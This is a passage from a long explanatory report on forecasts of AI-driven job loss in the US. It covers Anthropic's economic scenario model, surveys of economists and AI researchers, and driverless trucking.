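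By June, Amodei saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, as he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He gave no percentage or date. The 2025 figures could describe a deep slump that ends after a few years, whereas enduring job loss means employment doesn't recover.

The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the June essay allows for both outcomes. It distinguishes a temporary shock from an "enduring restructuring", in which the demand for human labour stays much lower, and it ties the response to the unemployment rate:

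- At about 5 percent, Anthropic suggests preparing, for example with wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs and investment accounts that give every American a stake in AI's profits.
- At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits and support government rules to slow the pace of displacement.
- Above past peaks, it expects a large share of the workforce to need income support for years.

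Anthropic warns that some measures meant for a temporary shock could do harm if the shock lasts, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job.

*Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company also announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects. The headline goes further than the framework, in which Anthropic lists taxes on AI use among several possible revenue sources for the worst case but says it is not ready to advocate any of them.

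### Whether the two numbers fit together

There is no agreed count of entry-level white-collar jobs, so the test uses several. About 62 percent of American workers, or 102 million people on March 2026 figures, have white-collar jobs by the broad definition in Anthropic's model, which includes teachers and nurses. The table adds the jobs lost to the 7.2 million people already unemployed that month.

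| Assumed entry-level share of white-collar jobs | Jobs lost if half disappear | Unemployment if nobody finds other work | Unemployment if half find other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 million | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| 30% | 15 million | 13.2% | 8.7% |
| 40% | 20 million | 16.2% | 10.2% |

The lower end of Amodei's unemployment range, 10 percent, is consistent with losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs if a fifth of white-collar jobs are entry-level and everyone who loses one keeps looking for work without finding any. The upper end, 20 percent, is much harder to reach because it would mean about 27 million more people out of work. More than half of all white-collar jobs would have to be entry-level, or the losses would have to spread to experienced staff or to shops and restaurants that lose business when office workers lose their pay.

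The middle row matches Goldman Sachs's estimate of 15 million displaced workers. Yet the bank's historical ratio implies that unemployment would rise by only about one percentage point, even if all of them lost their jobs within five years. Amodei and the bank may disagree more about what happens to displaced workers than about how many there will be.

### Why Amodei expects a harder recovery

Many economists suspect Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He answers them at length in his January essay. He accepts that farm workers all found new work, first in factories and later in offices, but gives three main reasons why he would "bet pretty strongly" against the same thing happening with AI.

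One is speed, though he concedes that speed alone makes a transition more painful without making it permanent. Another is that AI improves from the bottom of the ability range upwards, so it might displace people of lower cognitive ability across all professions, and retraining would not help them much.

Amodei's most important reason is the breadth of work AI could affect. A graduate who can't get a job in finance might normally try consulting or law, which call for similar abilities, but AI could disrupt all three at once. It could also do many of the new jobs that would otherwise replace the old ones. If he is right, the history of farming is a poor guide. But the argument applies only to mental work. It doesn't rule out displaced office workers moving into physical or face-to-face jobs, though such a move is hard.

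Other critics question his motives, because a forecast that AI will replace staff also advertises AI to employers who want to cut costs. When Axios asked Amodei about the charge of hype, he replied that sceptics should ask themselves what would happen if the warnings were right, which doesn't answer the charge. His better defence is that he suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, which he acknowledged was against his own financial interest. Anthropic's own research has also been less alarming than his warnings. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, who leads that research, did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027.

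Amodei gave no calculation for either figure, so nobody can check them. This is a more serious weakness than his motive, because a motive doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong.

Hoque, in *Stop calling it inevitable*, objects that Amodei talks about job losses as if they were simply happening, when his company is building the technology that would cause them. Anthropic answers that a firm that slows down alone loses its market to competitors, so any limits have to apply to every firm. That may explain why Anthropic carries on, but it also means the losses depend partly on what governments and companies choose to do.

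The economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* thinks such forecasts dismiss American workers too readily. But she wants the government to plan for mass unemployment, because the country already fails many people who are out of work.

### Two other warnings from early 2026

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, went further than Amodei. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks in computer-based office work within 12 to 18 months (between February and August 2027). His prediction is about AI's capabilities, so it could come true without a matching fall in employment. The prediction still looks unlikely, because the strongest models in Hong's test fell short of an employee's standard.

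In the same month, Citrini Research, which publishes investment analysis, imagined US unemployment of 10.2 percent in June 2028. It wrote the piece as a memo from that date and called it a scenario, not a prediction. It didn't calculate the 10.2 percent figure, which is part of the story. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, the people laid off spend less, and companies cut more staff as sales fall. This spiral is one way Amodei's first number could lead to his second, since it would also destroy jobs that AI can't do.

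### How Anthropic's model works

Korinek and colleagues chose values for how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, then calculated what those values would mean for jobs, pay and unemployment at the start of 2030.

The model behind Anthropic's scenarios treats every job as a bundle of tasks. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's plain-language version with an interactive tool, uses the example of a nurse. AI can't bathe a patient, but it might help the nurse draft discharge instructions and take over ordering supplies. It might also give her new tasks, such as reviewing a care plan that AI has proposed. The model counts each instance of a task separately, so AI can order supplies on one ward while a nurse still orders them on another.

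Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. In their model, AI affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 percent of workers. The other group includes builders, drivers, cleaners and cooks. The division is rough. Registered nurses belong to the cognitive group, yet Anthropic's web page mentions nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

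Five inputs describe AI in each scenario.

| Input, for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected: share of all work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of that work in which people actually use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task: rise in productivity where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share automated: part of this work that AI does in place of a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
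| New tasks created for people, per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues put both inputs much lower in mid-2026, at 14 and 10 percent, or 1.4 percent of all work.

For productivity, they start from the same rule as Acemoglu. In the substantial scenario, labour accounts for 60 percent of costs, AI does 12 percent of the work, and the gain per task is 0.45 (57 percent, expressed as a natural logarithm):

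**0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45 ≈ 3.2 percent higher productivity**

AI automates three-quarters of that 12 percent, or 9 percent of all work. New tasks give a quarter of this back to people, leaving 6.75 percent. AI also saves some labour where it only helps workers, which brings the total saved to about 7.4 percent of the country's labour.

In the model, these people spread across all the work that people still do, including the remaining cognitive tasks, because demand for all of it rises as the economy gets richer. If workers could move freely, jobs outside cognitive work would grow by about 7.4 percent. There are about 0.6 times as many of those jobs as cognitive jobs, so cognitive employment would fall by about 4.5 percent. The full model, which counts only from mid-2026 and allows for delays, gives a fall of 3.9 percent.

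### The substitution parameter

When AI helps workers, the labour it saves depends on the substitution parameter, which measures how far demand shifts towards a task when it becomes cheaper than others. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. Suppose AI lets lawyers review a contract with 10 percent less labour, and the price falls to match. With the parameter at 0.5, clients buy about 5 percent more reviews, so the work needs about 5 percent fewer lawyers. At 1, the extra demand would cancel out the saving, and above 1 the number of lawyers would grow.

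A value below 1 also makes human work a bottleneck. However cheap the tasks AI does become, the economy still needs the tasks that only people do, so a larger share of spending goes to those. This supports wages and partly offsets the income workers lose when AI takes over other tasks.

Published estimates of this parameter range from below 1 to above it. In the extreme scenario, the choice of value affects the number of people who have to change occupation less than it might seem, because AI replaces workers in 90 percent of the tasks it does there and helps them in only 10 percent.

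### Slow wages and the search for other work

When AI reduces the demand for cognitive workers, either their pay falls or some of them lose their jobs. If pay fell at once, employers would keep most of them. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay adjusts slowly, closing half the gap to its new level each year, and that employers lay off the workers they don't want to employ at the current wage.

There is no agreed figure for how quickly pay adjusts. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, which suggests that pay adjusts much more slowly than in the model. But displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less, which suggests that it adjusts faster. Korinek and colleagues chose a value in between and then tested others.

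In the extreme scenario, the outcome depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. If it adjusts immediately, overall unemployment in 2030 is only 3.1 percent, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would without AI, so most of the harm doesn't show up in the unemployment rate. If pay closes only a tenth of the gap each year, unemployment reaches 15.2 percent, the highest in decades, and those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would without AI.

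People who lose cognitive jobs then look for work, mostly in their own field. In normal times, 19 percent of those who find a job move out of cognitive work. The share is 28 percent for sales and office workers but only 10 percent for managers and professionals, so better-paid workers may be less able or less willing to switch. This is some evidence against Amodei's fear that people at the bottom will have the fewest options.

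In the modest scenario, changing fields is as hard as usual. In the substantial scenario, looking for a job outside cognitive work is about half as effective as normal, and in the extreme scenario it is about a quarter as effective. Korinek and colleagues reason that moving will be harder when many people try it at once and employers have not yet created the jobs they need. They partly offset this by having growing occupations advertise new jobs faster in the more disruptive scenarios. Both the effectiveness of job searches and the speed of advertising are assumptions, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure them.

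### The results for 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (GDP), compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
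| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The fall of 21.5 percent applies to cognitive jobs only. Since these make up about 62 percent of employment, it is equivalent to about 13 percent of all workers:

**21.5% × 62.4% ≈ 13.4%**

At March 2026 employment, that is about 22 million jobs. Overall unemployment rises by 8.1 percentage points from its normal 3.8 percent, or about 14 million people, and the other 8 million or so workers move into other occupations. The same conversion gives about 4 million fewer cognitive jobs in the substantial scenario and half a million fewer in the modest one.

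In the extreme scenario, AI takes over about 43 percent of cognitive work, but cognitive jobs fall by only half as much because demand grows for the tasks AI leaves to people. The economy is a third larger, yet workers as a group gain almost nothing because nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would replace the income that cognitive workers lose.

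An unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is in the lower part of Amodei's range, and it comes a few months before his forecast period ends. Even with very slow wage adjustment, unemployment in the model stays well below 20 percent. In the substantial scenario, which Anthropic describes as a revolution in knowledge work, unemployment is lower than in many ordinary years.

### What the extreme scenario would require

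The extreme scenario requires several unlikely things to happen together. AI would need to be capable of helping with or taking over about 80 percent of all cognitive work, and people would have to use it for 60 percent of that work, up from 10 percent in mid-2026. The share of all work done with AI would grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. Anthropic thinks this would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

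Job losses depend as much on adoption as on capability. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it for only 20 percent of the work it could do, cognitive employment would fall by roughly 6 percent, calculated with the method used above for the substantial scenario.

The assumption that AI creates no new tasks for people also departs from the historical pattern. Korinek and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, then fell to about half their number over the next thirty years. No new tasks would appear for people only if AI could do both new and existing kinds of cognitive work, which is Amodei's argument about breadth. The scenario assumes he is right on that point and shows what would follow, so it is not evidence that he is right.

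Korinek and colleagues say the three scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They also say nobody can yet rule out any of the three, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Low unemployment in late 2026 is consistent with all of them. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) quotes Korinek as expecting the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing. Those measures should give an earlier signal than unemployment.

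### What 10,980 Americans expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about the model's inputs. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

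The typical respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. The typical respondent also expected finding a new job to take about eight months, compared with three in normal times. When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was an unemployment rate of 4.6 percent, the same as in the substantial scenario. About 10 percent of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

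The results match the substantial scenario partly because Korinek and colleagues took the inputs they had not asked about, such as new tasks and wage adjustment, from that scenario. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation, and nobody was asked to forecast unemployment directly.

People also expected much less of AI in their own work. The typical cognitive worker's answers about the eight tasks implied that AI could do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but the same group said 27 percent when asked about their own hours. Twenty-seven percent of cognitive work would be about 17 percent of all work, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, or they may know about parts of their jobs that the eight tasks leave out.

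### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out recessions and the spiral Citrini imagined, in which job losses reduce spending and cause more job losses. Including them would probably raise unemployment in the extreme scenario. The model also assumes no rapid progress in robots, so displaced office workers can still move into physical jobs, which pay a third more than they would without AI. If robots took over much of that work too, those workers would have fewer jobs to move into. The model also omits government policy, which could slow the losses or help people through them.

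Many economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, and Anthropic lists the criticisms it has not yet resolved. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. This matters because a higher substitution parameter or more new tasks could turn the model's losses into gains. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Several wanted Anthropic to be clearer that the model leaves out the extra demand from building data centres.

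Reviewers also pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. The model also assumes that nobody gives up looking for work, so all the job loss shows up as unemployment, which would not happen in reality.

The model also can't produce permanent mass unemployment, because Korinek and colleagues assume that displaced workers eventually move to occupations where demand is growing, and that pay in the two groups then evens out. Cognitive jobs may disappear permanently, but the people who held them are unemployed only until they find other work, however long that takes. The model therefore can't be used to test the "enduring job loss" that Amodei wrote about in June, which would require overall demand for human work to stay low.

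## What economists and forecasters expect by 2030 and 2050

Anthropic gives no probabilities for its three scenarios, and its model assumes that nobody gives up looking for work. Karger and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, addressed both limitations in a survey published in March 2026. They asked economists and other forecasters how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and how each would affect labor force participation, the share of American adults working or looking for work.

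### Who answered, and what they had to imagine

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The final sample had four main groups:

- 69 economists, nearly all of whom study AI or economic growth and technology
- 52 AI experts, of whom 27 work in the industry and 25 in policy research
- 38 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments
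- 401 members of the public

Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. Karger and colleagues also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but just two from that group are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups.

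Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary.

| Ability at the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take an expert a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Outdoes or matches every human freelancer |
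| Office work | Resolves most customer complaints | Can replace nearly a whole customer service team | Outdoes or matches every customer service agent, paralegal and bookkeeper |
| Research | Writes good literature reviews | Helps laboratories make rapid, incremental advances | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Load one in any US home as fast as most people | Do chores and fix plumbing in any home in the world |
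| Cars | Cannot yet drive themselves everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | Are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| **Economists' average probability** | **38.6%** | **47.4%** | **14.0%** |

Economists disagreed about how likely the rapid scenario was. A quarter of them gave it less than about a 7 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. On average, superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

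### Participation falls, unemployment barely moves

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. The overall forecasts reflect all of a respondent's beliefs, including how likely each scenario is. The brackets show the median low and high forecasts. Respondents saw a 10 percent chance that the result would be below their low forecast and a 10 percent chance that it would be above their high one.

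| Forecast | Start of 2030 | Start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation, overall | 61.0% (57.3–65.0%) | 58.3% (50.0–65.0%) |
| Participation, rapid progress | 59.3% (54.7–62.3%) | 55.0% (45.5–61.0%) |
| Unemployment, overall | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Unemployment, rapid progress | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Participation was 62.6 percent in January 2025. A fall to 59.3 percent would be about as large as the drop at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, but Karger and colleagues expect it would last longer. The 2030 figures allow very little time for AI to affect jobs, because they are for the start of that year, while the scenarios describe the end of it.

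The typical economist expected unemployment of 6 percent even with rapid progress, far below the 10 to 20 percent in Amodei's warning. AI experts were more pessimistic, with a median forecast of 8 percent for 2050. The economists' forecasts were widely spread. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 3.8 percentage points. For the overall 2030 forecast, it was 2.5 points.

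The economists forecast low unemployment and falling participation, which means they expected most people who lose work to AI to stop looking for jobs. If they are right, the unemployment rate will be a poor guide to permanent job loss.

The pooled forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress also include a serious risk that the median doesn't show, about a one in seven chance that participation falls below 45 percent. Given the current adult population, that would mean more than 45 million fewer people in the labour force than at today's rate.

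### How seven points become ten million jobs

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would cost about 10 million jobs by 2050. They start from participation of 62 percent in February 2026 and compare the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which the median forecast for 2050 is 59.2 percent:

**fall with rapid progress: 62 − 55.0 = 7.0 points**

**fall with slow progress: 62 − 59.2 = 2.8 points**

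**difference due to AI: 7.0 − 2.8 = 4.2 points**

**4.2% × 270 million adults ≈ 11 million people**

They round this down to 10 million because the calculation is rough. They attribute the remaining 2.8 points to the ageing population and other trends unrelated to AI. By this calculation, AI causes 60 percent of the fall, though they write "roughly half" in their summary.

The 11 million are people missing from the labour force, which includes the unemployed. The economists also expected the unemployment rate to be one percentage point higher with rapid progress than with slow, so in total about 12 million fewer people would have jobs.

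The estimate assumes that AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario. Karger and colleagues note that the Congressional Budget Office projects participation of 62.2 percent in 2050. Compared with that projection, the rapid scenario has about 19 million fewer people in the labour force. Some of this larger gap probably reflects disagreement about ageing or immigration, so not all of it should be attributed to AI.

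The 10 million is also a forecast for a scenario that the economists considered unlikely. Their overall forecast for 2050 is only 0.9 points below the slow scenario, or about 2.4 million people. The median for moderate progress is 57.0 percent, about 6 million people below the slow scenario. Weighting each scenario's gap by its probability gives an expected loss of about 4.4 million. The two results differ partly because medians from separate questions don't have to add up. Either way, the typical economist expected AI to shrink the labour force by a few million people over 25 years.

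### Clerks and machine operators down, carers up

Karger and colleagues also asked which occupations would have more workers in 2030 than in 2025. Economists were most likely to expect growth among health professionals, personal care workers, personal service workers and the armed forces. They were most likely to expect decline among general and keyboard clerks, other clerical staff, assemblers, and plant and machine operators. This broadly matches the government's projections, in which office support shrinks and care grows.

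The answers show how many economists expected each occupation to grow, but not how much growth they expected. Each economist saw only 10 of the 43 occupational groups, so about 16 economists judged each one. Assuming rapid progress made no statistically clear difference to the ranking. The ranking also didn't match a standard measure of exposure to language models, which suggests that the economists were also thinking about ageing, trade and older kinds of automation.

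The economists expected rapid progress to cut blue-collar work from 13 to 8 percent of the labour force by 2050 and leave white-collar work at about 20 percent. Karger and colleagues sorted jobs by industry, so "blue-collar" covers everyone in mining, construction and manufacturing, including a factory's accountants. Truck drivers in the transport industry count as service workers. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will take more desk jobs or more physical ones, although it looks like the reverse of most warnings about AI.

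### What the experts disagree about

Economists can give different forecasts for 2050 because they disagree about how capable AI will be or about what capable AI would do to jobs.

Suppose two economists both expect participation of 55 percent with rapid progress and 59 percent without it. One gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent. Their overall forecasts are 58.6 and 57.8 percent, less than a point apart. Now suppose both give it a 20 percent chance, but one expects participation of 60 percent in any case, while the other expects 50 percent with rapid progress and 57 percent without. Their forecasts are 60 and 55.6 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

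Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the variance, or spread, of the economists' actual forecasts. They separated both kinds from each economist's stated uncertainty about her own forecast.

| Source of the spread in forecasts of participation in 2050 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about participation, for a given level of AI | 56.7% |
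| Disagreement between economists about participation, for a given level of AI | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which level of AI will arrive | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level of AI will arrive | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's effects therefore accounts for far more of the spread than disagreement about its progress. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The economists' odds for the rapid scenario varied widely, but this had little effect on the forecasts because most economists expected participation to differ by only a few points between scenarios.

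The method also understates disagreement about AI progress. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so a dispute over which of those two will happen counts as a dispute about AI's effects. They also acknowledge that two people who chose the same scenario may have pictured different AI abilities, such as brilliant software with clumsy robots.

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. That may be true of the gap between AI companies and everyone else, even if economists disagree with one another mostly about AI's effects. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the US public and found that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. But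 in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The most quoted dates for full automation come from surveys of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They called the second milestone full automation of labour.

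The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance. The first edition, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents and put a 50 percent chance of full automation of labour 122 years away.

| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two dates in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, ignore adoption, and exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

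Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought difficulties to mind. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may have ignored the instruction about adoption and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone.

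Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the last mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They state that the later date requires "economic deployment", which the question had told respondents to ignore.

Other changes to the questions also moved the dates by many years. Half the respondents in 2023 estimated the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's 34. In a 2018 survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), the median respondent expected an even chance that AI could do 90 percent of the tasks humans are paid to do within 25 years, and 99 percent within 50.

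The 2116 forecast is therefore weak evidence that people have ninety years before machines can do all jobs, and the 2047 forecast, from the same survey, is no more reliable. The change from 2164 to 2116 is more informative because the answer to the same question moved 48 years closer in a single year, though a forecast that can move so far so quickly is not much use for planning.

### How much these forecasts are worth

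AI has already reached some milestones earlier than survey respondents expected. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both took about three years. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, in October 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI a month later.

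The economists' slow scenario also looks out of date, at least for programming. In that scenario, AI in 2030 does half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert a day, but by late 2026 AI agents were already often finishing software tasks of that length. The scenarios also include household robots, whose progress has to be judged separately.

Karger and colleagues compared their main survey with a separate panel that answered similar questions in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the main survey. Yet the panel did not expect more people to leave work. Its median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 55 percent under rapid progress, the same as the main survey's, and 60 percent overall, slightly higher than the main survey's. The two groups had different members, which may explain part of these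 results.

They may be right, because AI could become more capable than expected without employers using it more than expected. To explain their modest forecasts of economic growth, economists in the main survey most often cited slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity. For their forecasts of labor force participation, they most often cited job losses to AI, moves into new kinds of work, demographic change and past participation rates. Even with rapid progress, they expected AI to assist only 24 percent of working hours in 2030. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change in jobs by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when employers would have had almost twenty years to adopt AI that is at least as good as any paralegal or programmer. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data,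 which the survey displayed prominently.

No group's track record settles whose forecasts to believe. AI researchers know the technology but have no special knowledge of labour markets. Superforecasters earned that title by accurately forecasting geopolitical questions, which is limited evidence that they can forecast the economy 25 years ahead. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few long-range AI forecasts have come due for anyone to check how accurate such forecasters are. The first real test of the forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey comes in 2030.

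A recession could complicate that test. If Goldman Sachs is right that employers save most of their automation for recessions, few of the job losses may appear before the next one. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists questioned in November 2026 most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later. They thought the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending, so investors may lose faith in AI during the same recession that pushes employers to automate.

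For now, the surveys are most useful for showing how uncertain informed people are. The economists' range for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, 45.5 to 61 percent, is better supported than the figure of 10 million jobs calculated from its midpoint.

### The economists' letter of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab released an open letter calling on institutions to prepare for AI's effects on the economy. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed.

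The four-sentence letter says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. It asks leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

The signatories did not predict how many jobs AI would eliminate, how likely large losses were, or whether displaced workers would find other work. The letter's ten-year period refers to AI's abilities, and the letter gives no date for any effect on jobs. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance and expects unemployment of 5 percent in 2030 could still sign it, because a small chance of a very large loss is reason enough to prepare. The letter is good evidence that many leading economists take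 that chance seriously, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of job losses.

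## Drivers, warehouse workers and other physical jobs

Anthropic's three scenarios assume no rapid progress in robots, and several other estimates exclude robots, so they cover little manual work. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, rate AI agents at 0.95 out of 1 for written comprehension, 0.10 for manual dexterity and zero for strength. The zero is fair for software, but other machines, such as forklifts, do have strength, so it isn't evidence that machines can't do physical jobs.

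Physical work raises problems that office work doesn't. A language model that can draft one contract can draft a million at little extra cost, whereas manufacturers have to build every robot, and each one works in only one place at a time. A robot plumber would have to work in a different bathroom every day, with pipes it can't see and fittings that have rusted solid. Mistakes also matter more, because an employer can throw away a bad draft but can't undo a crash. Regulators and insurers therefore want evidence of safety first, and gathering it can take years.

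### An index built on Moravec's paradox

People find chess hard and crossing a cluttered room easy, but for machines the reverse has been true. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988, and it is now called Moravec's paradox. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses it to rank jobs by how automatable they are in principle, regardless of what current AI can do. One explanation for the paradox is that evolution had far longer to refine movement and perception than algebra. Skills that evolved late should vary more between people, so Schaal treated wide variation in human performance as a sign that a task will be easy for machines.

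Three language models scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on this and three other factors: how much training data exists, how much the task depends on know-how people can't put into words, and whether the human brain has a built-in advantage. An occupation's exposure is the average of the four scores across its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked as the most exposed, and riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters as the least. Among broad groups, management, science and engineering ranked highest, and maintenance, farming and construction lowest.

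This ranking conflicts with indices from before ChatGPT, including Frey and Osborne's, which gave graphic designers an 8 percent probability of automation and roofers 90 percent. It agrees more closely with a well-known set of ratings of what GPT-4 could do, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Schaal takes this as support for the method, but it is weaker support than it looks because both studies had language models rate the same list of tasks. Schaal also acknowledges that the examples in the instructions may have influenced the scores.

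The index has no dates or prices, so it can't show how long physical jobs will stay protected. Driving should be hard for machines by the same logic, since most adults do it competently and much of it is perception. It was hard, and many companies failed, but passengers in 13 American metropolitan areas can now hire a driverless car.

### Driverless trucks and taxis

The United States had 2,235,100 heavy-truck drivers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, which projects 89,300 more by 2034. In 2016 President Obama's economic advisers thought automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs of all kinds, but they didn't say when. In 2018 the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that 294,000 trucking jobs were at risk. He expected trucks to drive themselves on highways while people still drove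 them on city streets.

More recent figures are no closer together. According to Rowe's *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade* (2025), Senate staff predicted in their October 2025 report that 47 percent of truck-driving jobs would be lost within a decade. That would be about 1.05 million jobs. The Teamsters union claims that driverless trucks threaten 200,000 jobs, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026).

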